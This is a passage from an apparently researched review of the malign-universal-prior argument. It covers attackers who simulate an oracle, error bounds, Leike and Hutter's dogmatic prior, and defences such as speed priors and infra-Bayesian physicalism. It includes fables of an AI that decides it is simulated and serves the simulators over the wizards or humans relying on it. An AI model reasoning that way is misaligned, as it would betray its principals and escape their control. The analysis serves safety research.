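The oracle can fail the people who rely on it even if its belief is correct. When a farmer in the surrendered territory protests, the oracle explains that it is probably in a simulation built to influence oracles. The farmer asks why anyone would simulate his life in detail for that purpose. The oracle dismisses this objection because it assumes the farmer doesn't exist, though it agrees that the objection would be good if he did.

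Suppose that for each real crisis there are ten simulations of the whole Earth and a million that contain only an oracle and its observations. The oracle's chance of being real is about one in a million. The farmer exists only in the real world and the ten simulations of the whole Earth, so his chance is one in eleven. Both have reasoned correctly from the same facts, but the oracle assigns nearly all its probability to simulations that don't contain the farmer.

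Matolcsi thinks the larger mistake was to ask for probabilities at all. The decision matters far more in the real universe, where it may settle the fate of many planets, than in a small simulation. If it matters a billion times as much there, then even with a 1% chance of being real, the expected stakes are about ten million times higher in the real case than in the simulated one. A decision-maker who multiplied probabilities by stakes would therefore act as if the situation were real. Matolcsi would consider it a fair deal if the simulators offered something of comparable value, such as resources in their own universe.

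AIXI multiplies probabilities by stakes, but measures stakes by its own reward. A reward of 1 counts the same whether the program that returns it simulates a galaxy or a single sensor, so attackers can match the stakes of the real world by outputting the right rewards. Matolcsi's correction works only for an agent that cares about what happens in the world.

The universal prior enters Matolcsi's argument only to make the counting possible. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so the fraction that are real would be undefined. To avoid this, each observer's moment needs a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The universal prior gives a moment more weight when the universe and the moment's place in it have shorter descriptions. Simulators might then need only one simulation, in a place with a short description. Matolcsi finds it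 natural to weight universes by simplicity but "very wacky" to do the same for moments, because people would then count for more if they lived near something easy to describe, such as the hottest object in the universe.

He also thinks his version makes several earlier disputes irrelevant, such as whether life can arise in a tiny Turing machine, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours. His version avoids guessing the length of read-out rules but requires guessing how many civilisations run such simulations. It also requires simulated oracles to exist, whereas Christiano's attackers only need to write down the right sequence.

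### A predictor that does not expect to be a computer

Wyeth changed his mind after conversations at a conference, especially with the researcher Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat argued that Solomonoff induction has no built-in tendency to expect that an agent or predictor is computing it, so it doesn't expect to be running on a computer. People have good reason to expect that any predictor they use is running on one, because whatever makes inferences about our universe is presumably part of that universe.

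Without the expectation of being simulated, the honest hypothesis must use bits to pick out the predictor's camera from everything else in the universe. Under the universal prior, it is a large coincidence that the data come from a predictor's camera at all, and attackers can use the anthropic update to account for much of it.

A reasoner that knew it was a physical predictor would have no coincidence to explain. In the earlier invented example, the honest hypothesis has a length of 230 bits and the attackers' has 130. Suppose that programs whose read-out rules find an important predictor's sensor have a combined weight of $2^{-200}$. If the reasoner considers only those programs, it multiplies their weights by $2^{200}$, which gives the honest hypothesis an effective length of 30 bits. Even if the reasoner keeps half of its confidence in the original prior as a precaution, the honest hypothesis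 has 31 bits and the attackers' has 131, so the attackers go from 100 bits ahead to 100 bits behind.

The restriction must be on where a program reads its data. Keeping every program that prints a predictor's data would not help, because the attackers' program prints the same data and its weight would grow by the same factor. Even then, the restriction doesn't exclude attackers who build a complete copy of the target, including its sensor and the computer that runs it. Their program reads a predictor's sensor, so its weight grows by the same factor as the honest program's. Against them, the reasoner is in the same position as Matolcsi's oracle, which knows that it is a machine. Eisenstat's explanation therefore accounts for attackers who only write to a channel, and Matolcsi's argument accounts for those who run simulations.

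Wyeth compares the attack to an argument for God addressed to a Cartesian dualist, someone who believes that the mind is separate from the physical world. The dualist might be surprised to be a thinking being instead of a rock. The argument is that a thinking being might have created the world and might take a personal interest in others like itself, so the dualist should find out what it wants and obey, in case it overturns the natural order as punishment. Wyeth summarizes this as "I think, therefore God exists." He had expected Solomonoff induction to reject the argument because God adds complexity. He now thinks it would give the argument more weight than people do, because it would have assigned a low probability to being inside a robot.

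The surprise, which Wyeth calls "apparently inappropriate", is a mistake only for a predictor that is part of its world. The exact universal prior can't be computed inside any of the universes it covers, so an ideal predictor that used it would be right not to expect to find itself in one of them. An approximation built inside our universe makes the mistake if it keeps the ideal predictor's assumptions. Wyeth leaves open whether the attack works on such an approximation.

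A review of Xu's post also uses a fable to trace the problem to Cartesianism. Seven wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence into a magic circle to save their world. The being soon understands that world's laws, and assuming that simulators exist would do little to explain them. But it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. It calculates that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate exactly its point of view, concludes that one of these civilisations is doing so, and sets out to serve the simulators instead of the wizards.

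The reviewer says this outcome requires an agent that prefers simple explanations, uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations and actions, and can work out which civilisations are common across possible universes. Solomonoff induction meets all three conditions, but other methods might too. The reviewer later added that the simulation hypothesis is much less convincing to the milkmaid, since attackers have little reason to target her. Matolcsi's farmer has the same advantage over the oracle.

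In the same discussion, one participant couldn't imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this type. The reviewer answered that the participant had never seen a developed theory of this kind, which might, for instance, explain the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. No such theory exists, so the fable shows how the inference would go but doesn't show that the evidence supports it.

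### What a Cartesian agent leaves out

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) criticises models of rational action that treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment. It calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they seem to be made of different stuff from the world they reason about. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* likens AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating the player.

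Two games with AIXItl, a version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, show what this picture omits. In one game, set in a toy universe called Botworld, a robot with cargo worth $1 meets another with cargo worth $100. The second robot will trade only if it can read in the first robot's memory that the first has committed to the exchange. AIXItl controls the first robot's output register and nothing else in its memory, so it can never make the commitment, however long it trains. In the other game, a partner refuses to cooperate with any robot whose processor heats up. AIXItl's processor always heats up because AIXItl searches through a vast number of programs before every move.

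In both games, the agent's calculations affect the world not only through its chosen actions, and none of its hypotheses allow for this. This omission also makes the agent's location look like a coincidence, because none of its hypotheses start from the fact that a computer in the world is doing the calculating.

Predicting the agent's actions along with its observations doesn't automatically fix this. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* analyses an agent that treats both as a single sequence drawn from the universal prior. For some adversarially chosen actions, the agent never reliably learns even that each observation copies the action before it. Rescaling the predicted probabilities to sum to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment. Neither result gives the agent the knowledge that it is a computer, so a program still needs bits to locate the agent.

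One could also deny that specifying which observer one is should add any bits to a hypothesis. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a November 2025 post about theories of consciousness, divides a model of the world into physics, a "phenomenal bridge" that turns a region of space and time into observations, and a pointer to one region. It considers the objection that physics should be simple but a theory of which observer one is need not be. It replies that Solomonoff induction counts the length of every part, so anyone who objects should propose a different theory of rationality. A commenter suggested that the program shouldn't have to specify the bridge if experience follows necessarily from physics, but the program would still need the pointer and instructions for what to print. The post mentions the worry about manipulated priors only in passing, and it doesn't show whether the attackers'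 pointer is shorter.

### An AI that is nearly certain it is simulated

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the target's beliefs in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a superintelligence that runs many copies of AIs similar to ours, so that our AI can't tell whether it is one of them.

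*We can imagine two regimes* (Christiano, 2015) argues that if an AI makes only a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations, people can correct them and limit the damage, although the errors might occur in many systems at once. An AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation might make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano called that a failure of learning, since an AI that had wrongly expected interference a hundred times should have learned not to expect it.

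Yudkowsky asked whether an AI that expects to be simulated is making an error. If the AI gives in only when it correctly predicts that distant superintelligences are running millions of copies of it, the superintelligences have a reason to run those copies, and copying an early AI takes them few resources. The belief is then well founded, so a safeguard that removes only false beliefs won't remove it.

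Christiano replied that the mistake is to treat all observers with the same experiences as equally likely, and that calling the resulting beliefs true or false assumes too much philosophy. AIXI doesn't assume that these observers are equally likely. It competes with every predictor, including simple ones that reject the simulation argument, so its confidence that it is in a simulation has a limit. He left open whether that limit would be 50% or 99.999%.

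The number of errors is limited because each one eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong bit. Whenever the universal prior gives 99.999% to a bit that doesn't occur, it loses at least 99.999% of its remaining weight, or about 16.6 bits. If a predictor that rejects the simulation argument and forecasts correctly starts with a share of $2^{-50}$, the prior can make at most three such errors.

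But a target can remain almost certain that it is in a simulation without making any confident error. Suppose there are 1,000 moments at which simulators might interfere, and the simulations for each moment have ten times the weight of the real world. Together, the simulations outweigh the real world 10,000 to 1. The target is 99.99% sure that it is in a simulation, but it assigns a probability of only about 0.1% to interference at the first moment. After 500 moments without interference, it is still 99.98% sure that it is in a simulation.

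In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai argues that simulators can stop each simulation some time after interfering and start another from an untouched copy of the real history, so years without interference need not be evidence against being in a simulation. Wyeth answers that moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes, so the target should eventually learn that nobody will interfere. He concedes that this could take many years, and that the target might expect interference again around important decisions.

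A commenter on Wyeth's post argued that the real danger to the target is a mistaken prior. Serving the inhabitants of other universes is a reasonable trade if the universal prior gives those universes the weight they deserve. But if it gives too much weight to universes that are a few bits simpler, the target gives up its own universe for a small share of one that matters less than it thinks. The target can't tell from observation which is the case while the simulated and real histories agree. Wyeth replied that the target starts learning as soon as they differ, for example when a promised reward fails to arrive. The commenter pointed out that by then the target may already have done something irreversible.

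## How much harm false predictions can do

The damage attackers can do depends on how often the target is wrong and on what it does while it is wrong. For a sequence predictor, the error bound limits the number of mistakes, even when attackers are trying to cause them, but not the harm a single mistake can do.

### What the error bound allows

Suppose the honest hypothesis is 300 bits long and predicts every bit of the target's data correctly. The universal prior's total log loss is then at most 300 bits, however long the data run. A forecast that gives the true next bit a probability below one half loses more than 1 bit, so there can be at most 300 such forecasts. A forecast that gives a false bit a probability of 99.9% loses about 10 bits, so there can be only about 30 of those. Slight distortions can happen far more often, and the predictor could give a false bit a probability of 1% about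 20,000 times.

The proof uses only the weight of the honest program, so it holds no matter what the other programs print or how clever their inhabitants are. By the time the attackers act, they usually have less than the full 300 bits to work with. Let $s$ be the honest hypothesis's current share of the weight. The honest program never drops out, so the total loss still to come is at most

$$\log_2\frac{1}{s}$$

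If a 200-bit attacker hypothesis has fitted the data so far and outweighs everything else, $s$ is about $2^{-100}$. The attackers can then cause about 100 more bits of loss, which is their lead in bits.

The target can't use this to work out how many mistakes it has left, because no general method can compute the length of the honest hypothesis. After 40 mistakes, nobody knows whether there will be another.

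### Programs that deviate at different times

A deterministic program can make only one false prediction, because the true bit eliminates it. In the example, the 200-bit program's single false bit increases the predictor's loss by 100 bits.

To mislead the target repeatedly, attackers need a family of programs that deviate at different times. These programs may all simulate the same universe and differ only in the tape bits that settle when the inhabitants act, but those bits add to each program's length. Let the family have $r$ times the weight of the honest hypothesis, and let $w_t$ be the fraction of the family's weight on programs that deviate at time $t$. The fractions add up to at most 1. If all other programs are negligible, the probability of the false bit at time $n$ is

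$$\frac{r\,w_n}{1+r\,(w_n+w_{n+1}+w_{n+2}+\cdots)}$$

The programs that are still waiting print the true bit at time $n$, so they dilute the false one.

Suppose $r$ is $2^{100}$ and the family divides its weight equally among 1,024 moments. At the first moment, the false bit gets a probability of about 0.1%. This probability rises as programs drop out, but reaches about one half only when two programs are left. The first 1,023 attempts add a total of 10 bits to the predictor's log loss. The last program still has a lead of 90 bits, so the predictor gives its false bit a probability of almost 1.

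To mislead the predictor repeatedly, a family of programs must put most of its remaining weight on each deviation. The predictor gives a false bit a probability above one half only if the programs that print it outweigh the honest hypothesis and all the programs still waiting to deviate combined. The true bit then eliminates the programs that printed the false one, which leaves less than half of the total weight. A family that starts with $2^{100}$ times the weight of the honest hypothesis can therefore mislead the predictor at most 100 times, or about ten times if the predictor is to be 99.9% sure of each false bit.

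Xu argued that a program doesn't have to encode the moment of its treacherous turn, because its inhabitants work it out. This helps with only one deviation, since inhabitants who reason alike choose the same best moment. A later deviation needs a program whose inhabitants choose the second-best moment, or the tenth-best, and specifying that program takes extra bits.

### Moments with short descriptions

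In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth treats such a family as one probabilistic hypothesis that somebody will interfere at an unknown moment. He argues that moments with short descriptions become rarer, which follows from counting. Fewer than 1,024 moments have a description shorter than 10 bits. That is at most about one in a thousand of the first million moments, and one in a million of the first billion. More generally, Hutter shows that the weights $2^{-K(n)}$ add up to at most 1, so for most $n$ the weight is no more than $1/n$.

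Wyeth concedes that this rarity may protect the target only after a very long time, because the description length $K(n)$ grows so slowly with $n$. Apart from a constant, it is at most $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$. Attackers with a lead of 100 bits could therefore specify any step up to about $2^{87}$ and still outweigh the honest hypothesis. A camera that records a billion bits per second would take about five billion years to reach that step.

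Hutter's limit on individual errors is even looser. Take the true data up to some moment and add one wrong bit. No string of this kind is the beginning of another, so the weights of all of them add up to at most 1. From this it follows that the probability of a wrong bit at step $n$ is at most about

$$2^{\,2K(x)-K(n)}$$

where $K(x)$ is the description length of the whole true sequence. With 300 bits for the sequence, the exponent is $600-K(n)$, so the limit restricts nothing until a moment takes more than 600 bits to describe. No moment before about step $2^{580}$ does.

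The description of a decisive moment may never reach that length, however late the moment comes. If a 40-bit rule can pick the moment out of the target's data, for instance as the first time the camera records a certain kind of event, then a program of about 340 bits describes it. Such moments become rare, but the limit doesn't rule out a confident false prediction at any of them.

### Restarting from the unaltered history

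Wei Dai replies in Wyeth's post that simulators can keep restarting from an untouched copy of the real history, and infers that the simulations' combined weight doesn't fall relative to the real world as uneventful years go by. This reply might seem to avoid the bound.

The simulators gain no weight by reusing the same computing power for each restart, because a program's weight in the universal prior doesn't depend on how much computation it takes. Each simulation's weight depends on the length of the description that picks it out, and the weights of all these descriptions have a fixed total. A simulation that starts a billion years into the project already has its share of that total at the outset. Restarting is therefore one way of choosing the fractions $w_t$, and the loss it can cause has the same limit as before.

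The simulators can choose a schedule that never ends. Let $t$ count the moments at which they might interfere, and let

$$w_t=\frac{1}{t(t+1)}$$

These fractions add up to 1, and $1/n$ of the family has not yet deviated when the $n$th moment arrives. If $r$ is $2^{100}$, the simulations still outweigh the real world by more than $10^{24}$ to 1 after a million moments without interference. But only about one in a million of the remaining programs, by weight, deviates at the next moment, so the target gives interference a probability of about one in a million. Wei Dai's reply thus explains how a target could stay almost certain that it is in a simulation, but it doesn't let the simulators cause confident false predictions indefinitely. To cause them, the simulators have to concentrate their weight on a few moments, and each false prediction that the target makes confidently reduces their lead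 over the real world.

### One irreversible decision

The simulators may need only one false prediction. Commenters on Wyeth's post argued about this in connection with a computable version of Solomonoff induction, which gives equal weight to all programs of a fixed length and stops each one after a fixed number of steps. Its defender pointed out that it obeys a similar error bound relative to any predictor short and fast enough to be among its programs. A sceptic answered that a program with goals of its own can predict well until a moment it has chosen carefully and then make its false prediction, so that its total error stays far below the bound. The defender replied that the bound covers the total loss over all the data. That is correct, but the bound still allows one well-timed error.

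A cautious target might delay its decision and collect more data. Christiano replies that the attackers can also wait, until the target faces a choice for which a misprediction would be catastrophic. He thinks waiting is probably less of a burden for them than gathering data is for the target. This seems right for attackers who imitate the data perfectly, since more data won't reduce their lead. Attackers who rely on an approximation lose a little weight with every bit of data, so collecting more does help against them.

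Christiano expects attackers to do much less damage when no single decision matters much. His post *low stakes alignment*, which is about training AI systems, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In the formal version, $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost, $k$ is the number of steps before the system can learn from a decision, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. The aim is to lose no more than a constant multiple of

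$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

compared with a system that does what people want. If $\rho$ is 1, $k$ is 10 and there are a million decisions, this expression is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision, and the loss per decision keeps shrinking as $T$ grows.

For a universal predictor, the total harm need not grow with $T$. Suppose a false forecast changes a decision only when the predictor assigns the false bit a probability above one half. With a 300-bit honest hypothesis and immediate feedback, the total harm is then at most $300\rho$. If feedback arrives $k$ steps late, false forecasts can affect several decisions before the predictor updates, and the limit rises to roughly $300k\rho$.

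This limit is reassuring if the worst outcome of a decision is getting wet without an umbrella. If one decision can give control of a planet to somebody else, $\rho$ is the value of everything the target has, and the limit is useless. Using the predictor to get a year of someone's thinking in advance also makes $k$ large, since people act on the whole forecast before any of the true bits arrive. A target that asked for help whenever its leading hypotheses disagreed might avoid such a mistake, but plain Solomonoff induction only averages their predictions.

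Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world in which big changes happen only through thousands of small steps, and AI systems make things steadily worse because people can't understand any of the steps. The error bound doesn't help there if the harm never appears in the data the predictor receives.

### Threats that nobody tests

A sequence predictor observes the true next bit regardless of its forecast, while AIXI observes only what follows the action it took. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's total prediction error is small, as in Solomonoff induction, but only for the actions it takes. AIXI generally doesn't learn the value of actions it doesn't take.

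If AIXI obeys a threat, it never tests it, so the attackers' program loses no weight and AIXI's loss can last forever. Suppose AIXI chooses between two levers every day, and the left one always gives a reward of 0.5. In the honest program, the right lever gives 1. In the attackers' program, which has more weight, pulling the right lever once ends all rewards forever. AIXI then pulls the left lever every day.

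Pulling the right lever once would show whether the threat is real. Refusing to pull it isn't obviously foolish, because if the threat were real, the test would be fatal. But by refusing, AIXI can lose half of the available reward forever without any of its predictions turning out to be false.

Wyeth noted that threats may therefore stay credible longer than promises. Once the agent does what the attackers ask, it sees them break their promise.

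The same problem arises when people ask a passive predictor to compare several options. Matolcsi's oracle forecasts the President's approval after a war and after a surrender, but humanity sees the result of only one. The error bound covers only the sequence that actually occurs, so it doesn't limit errors about the option humanity rejects. If humanity surrenders because of a false forecast about war, no observation ever counts against the programs that made that forecast.

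### An AIXI that obeys any policy

Leike and Hutter prove that a threat of this kind can control AIXI indefinitely. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and its value is the expected future reward, discounted over time and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their theorem is that for any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture of environments $\xi$, and any small positive number $\varepsilon$, there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ under which AIXI's only optimal choice is the next action of $\pi$, as long as AIXI has followed $\pi$ so far and $\xi$ gives $\pi$ a value above $\varepsilon$.

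The proof constructs an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. At the first departure, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

It is still universal, because it contains a share of $\xi$ and so gives every environment some weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts assign the same probability to everything it observes, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$.

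If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $\nu$ has about 99% of the weight at every step. Following $\pi$ is worth more than 0.01. Departing from it is worth nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1\approx 0.0099$$

AIXI therefore follows $\pi$, which produces no evidence against the threat. It deviates only if its expected future reward under $\pi$ falls so low that it has almost nothing to lose. Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior because $\pi$ can be an arbitrary ideology.

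In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior follows $\pi$ and earns an average of one third, while random guessing would earn one half. They add that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it looks only one step ahead, because the threat of hell doesn't deter such a short-sighted agent.

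AIXI also has the guarantee that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" shows that this guarantee is weak, because it holds for every policy, including the worst. For any policy and any rival that departs from it, some environment gives the policy full reward from the point of departure on and gives the rival none.

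### The choice of machine and the role of inhabitants

For a sequence predictor, changing the universal machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total loss. The theorem rules out a comparable guarantee for AIXI. Leike and Hutter calculate that when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a 7-bit prefix is enough to run an ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one. A predictor that switched to the dogmatic machine would therefore lose only a few extra bits in total, but AIXI could lose nearly all of its reward.

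Another of their constructions, the indifference prior, works for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps and two possible actions. The first $m$ bits of each program determine which of the agent's actions the machine reverses before they reach the environment. All patterns of reversal have equal weight, so every action has the same expected result and AIXI has no reason to prefer any. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from acting.

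Leike and Hutter consider their machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring short translations to and from a reference machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the reference machine.

The theorem doesn't involve inhabitants. Leike and Hutter give $\nu$ a large weight by choosing the machine, whereas attackers would have to get their weight from a universe that happens to have a short description. Nobody has shown that an ordinary machine gives that much weight to any universe whose inhabitants make threats. The environment $\nu$ also copies the whole mixture $\xi$, so no observation can count against it while the agent obeys. Inhabitants of a computable universe can't copy $\xi$, which is uncomputable, so they have to predict the target's actual observations, and a single error eliminates their program.

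If inhabitants did manage this, they would need surprisingly little extra weight to control AIXI. Let their program have $r$ times the weight of the honest one, and suppose obeying them has a value of $v$ under both programs. Disobeying is worth nothing under theirs and at most 1 under the honest one, so AIXI is certain to obey if

$$r>\frac{1}{v}-1$$

A lead of slightly more than 1 bit is enough when obedience is worth one third of the maximum, and the lead needed is still less than 7 bits when obedience is worth only 1% of the maximum.

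An agent that explored would test the threat. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that Thompson sampling, in which the agent sometimes picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts on it, can reduce the problem of bad priors. With the dogmatic prior above, the agent would pick $\xi$ about once in 101 draws. Against attackers with a lead of 100 bits, it would pick the honest hypothesis about once in $2^{100}$ draws. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, another exploring agent, has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

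## Changes to the prior or the agent that might prevent the attack

The attack works only if every step succeeds, so a defence needs to block just one. Some proposals change the prior, either by penalising long computations or by removing the bits the honest hypothesis needs to locate its sensor. Others change how the agent uses its forecasts.

### Penalising running time

The universal prior ignores how long a program runs, so attackers can use aeons of evolution and simulation without losing weight. A speed prior, an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, takes this advantage away. In a simple version, a program $p$ that runs for $t$ steps has the weight

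$$\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t}$$

Each doubling of the running time then costs one bit.

This penalty applies to the honest hypothesis too. In the earlier invented example, the honest hypothesis had 230 bits and the attackers' had 130. Suppose that simulating our universe as far as the camera takes $10^{120}$ steps, and that the attackers' hypothesis takes $10^{130}$ because it also has to simulate their own universe. The penalties are about 399 and 432 bits, which bring the totals to 629 and 562. Ten billion times more computation reduces the attackers' lead by only 33 bits, from 100 to 67.

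A program that doesn't simulate a universe at all could outweigh both programs. If a 500-bit program predicts the camera from rough rules about light and motion in $10^{12}$ steps, its total is 540 bits after adding the penalty for running time, and it outweighs the attackers by about four million to one. This competitor doesn't arise in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, because the prior there doesn't penalize slow programs. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes the same hope for a predictor that models a person in a sealed room without involving aliens.

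According to the post, a speed prior probably would not prevent the attack, because a manipulative program can also take shortcuts. It could reason in general terms about how likely aliens are to control the data, rather than simulate their universe, and this might take few bits and little time. A commenter couldn't see how such a program would know what the aliens would send without simulating them. That objection is strongest if the message depends on details of the aliens' history that no shortcut reveals.

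Christiano suggested a much harsher penalty. He thought that neural networks are probably safe from the attack if they never use the same parameters twice, because every step of a calculation then needs its own settings. The penalty would grow with the number of steps rather than with the logarithm of that number. It would also fall heavily on useful calculations that repeat an operation many times.

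### Cut-off induction and smaller inductors

The computable version of Solomonoff induction in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* still favours short programs, but it gives no weight to any that run past its time limit. The limit excludes attackers who could arise only in a program that simulates a whole universe.

A critic pointed out that the cut-off would usually exclude our own universe as well. The predictor would then work only because it searched an enormous number of programs and found one that happened to fit. The critic thought this program might well be another induction algorithm, faster and with a more sensible prior. The supporter of cut-offs did not object, and wanted only a computable predictor that works. Most sciences also rely on approximations instead of simulating particles.

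The supporter and the critic disagreed about whether an inner inductor would be shorter than a direct description of the world. The supporter argued that an inductor that finds and runs a program is almost never the shortest way to implement that program. The critic replied that the description of even a moderately complex world can easily be longer than that of an inductor.

Whether an inductor outweighs the best direct predictor depends on the inductor's own prior. The inductor starts without a description of the world and loses weight through bad forecasts while it learns one. Suppose the direct predictor is 1,000 bits long and the inductor is 300. If the inductor's prior gives the direct predictor a weight of $2^{-1000}$, bad forecasts can add 1,000 bits to the inductor's 300, for a total of 1,300, and it may never catch up. If its prior suits the world better and gives the direct predictor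 a weight of $2^{-600}$, the total is at most 900 bits and the inductor outweighs the direct predictor.

The critic's main worry was that the inductor might have goals of its own. The error bound allows one well-timed false forecast, so such an inductor could mislead the target without simulating a universe. The critic offered about $400 for an explanation of how error bounds could rule this out. The supporter conceded that programs on a real computer might try to trick the hardware.

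Another drawback of cut-offs is that Neth's dilemma applies to them. If two people choose different limits, their forecasts are not guaranteed to converge as they get more data.

### Building in the anthropic update

Attackers gain weight because they consider only data that matter to an important predictor. If the prior started with the same restriction, they would lose that advantage.

In a 2020 post, the forum user interstice divides the restriction into two parts. The "importance update" limits attention to data that people use for important decisions. The "lexical update" accounts for which universal machine they use. Interstice roughly guessed that describing our experiences directly takes more than 10,000 bits, mostly to specify our location, the input method and our branch of quantum history, while the laws of physics take a few hundred.

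Even a short, perfect definition of importance might not be enough. Let $U$ be the machine that determines which universes matter, and let $V$ be the machine on which the target's prior runs. Let $Q(U,V)$ give all the places where someone uses $V$ as a universal prior, weighted by their effect on programs that are short for $U$. An honest program that uses $Q$ must specify both machines and then pick out our place, which takes

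$$K_V(U)+K_V(V)+K_V(\text{us}\mid Q(U,V))$$

bits. The attackers need only

$$K_V(U)+K_V(\text{us}\mid Q(U,V))$$

because they can infer $V$ from the fact that their own universe has a short description on it. Their saving is $K_V(V)$, the number of bits that the machine needs to describe itself. Interstice first thought that a loss elsewhere would cancel this saving, since attackers in such universes would care less about programs that are short for $U$. After a reply from Christiano, interstice accepted that the saving was real.

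A suggestion in the comments on the 2017 post would address this gap too, by letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code in few bits. An honest program could then consist mostly of physics and an instruction to find where this code runs. The source code includes the universal machine, so the program no longer has to describe $V$ separately. The commenter also considered letting hypotheses use models of physics or read-out rules in few bits.

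This approach is weak because the designer has to anticipate everything the attackers might notice. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one participant feared that attackers would exploit any gap in a hand-written prior, and preferred a predictor that could notice the same things as any reasoner inside its hypotheses. Nobody has shown how to build one. Another participant thought most biases in a prior would be harmless, because attackers from universes the bias favours would tend to share it. They would spend their effort on targets that also fit the bias, and would compete less well against the true hypothesis.

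### Simulation warfare

A predictor that conditions on being a physical machine with certain data can still be misled if the aliens build more such machines. The 2017 post calls this simulation warfare. The aliens guess the data $x$ that people will feed to their predictor. They then build many predictors of the same kind and give each one $x$, followed by a message that would let the aliens take over the people's system. If there is one original predictor and 999,999 copies, all with equal weight, the original assigns the aliens' message a probability of 99.9999%. The anthropic update makes things worse because it concentrates the predictor's weight on the kind of machine that the aliens have built.

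Excluding simulated machines wouldn't be enough. With many galaxies available, the aliens could build "zoos" (real planets that resemble Earth) and use nanobots to influence what the person in the sealed room says. The predictors on these planets would be physical and would receive data from real people.

The designer could instead weight each predictor by how much of the universe its decisions affect, but would then have to know which parts matter before the predictor has learned anything. If the measure overvalues some region of space, the aliens can give their zoos access to it. The post gives a pessimistic view of getting the measure right, and reports that Christiano was pessimistic too.

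A commenter replied that an agent with the right goals needs no separate measure, because it would already multiply probabilities by stakes, as in Matolcsi's correction. The problem then becomes how the agent gets its goals. If it infers them from a person's behaviour, attackers who control its forecasts of that behaviour can also control the goals it infers.

The commenter suggests avoiding this by having the agent learn only from periods in which the honest and attacking hypotheses agree. Attackers presumably wait until late to deviate, so the agent would heavily discount times about which its leading hypotheses disagree. It might then learn what the person wants in the near term, such as acquiring resources or keeping options open, but not the person's final aims. Another participant found this reasonable for people who planned to use such an agent as a step towards a better one.

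### Hypotheses without a read-out rule

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) removes the read-out rule from hypotheses. An ordinary hypothesis has to print the agent's observations, so it must specify where in the universe they come from. In Kosoy's theory, a hypothesis describes the physical world and how it relates to the results of computations. A procedure shared by all hypotheses then determines which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if its physical state depends on that program's result. The agent knows its own source code and is present wherever the world runs that code, so the hypothesis needs no bits to specify the agent's location.

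"Infra-Bayesian" in the name means that a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and that the agent prepares for the worst of them. A hypothesis can therefore leave out the parts of the world that the agent lacks the computing power to model.

In the invented example, the honest hypothesis uses 150 of its 230 bits for the read-out rule, which leaves 80. The attackers use 40 of their 130 bits for theirs, which leaves 90, so they go from 100 bits ahead to 10 behind. However, 30 of their remaining bits are for guessing the target's data. Attackers with enough computing power to simulate all billion candidates wouldn't have to guess, so they would have 60 bits left and lead by 20. The theory can't remove the advantage of simpler physics, only that of a short read-out rule.

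Kosoy argued that without read-out rules, attackers would have to offer a better explanation of the laws of physics than the true hypothesis does, and asked what that explanation could be. Kosoy also suspected that agents in the same universe who used the theory would come to agree, but had not proved this or even stated it as an exact theorem.

Christiano argued that an agent that judges policies by their consequences could be safe, because attackers may dominate forecasts of its experiences without dominating what happens to the things it values. He warned that the danger returns if the agent learns its values by applying Solomonoff induction to its experiences, such as its observations of a person. The theory has a formula for evaluating policies but no probabilities for the agent's next observation, so it can't serve as a predictor.

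A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* proposed keeping the read-out rule but no longer rewarding it for being short. The prior would draw the physics from the universal prior, then pass its output through a random machine with a limited number of states. Honest and attacking hypotheses would both have a large allowance for this machine. Another participant had once considered a similar prior and found that the allowance could be used to select any program from a universe that runs them all. The commenter calculated that such a selection would get little weight: if it takes $n$ particular states in a random machine with $m$ states, the weight is about $m^{-n}$, far below the $2^{-n}$ for writing the program out. The commenter expected that a theorem was possible but didn't prove one.

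### Agents that predict themselves

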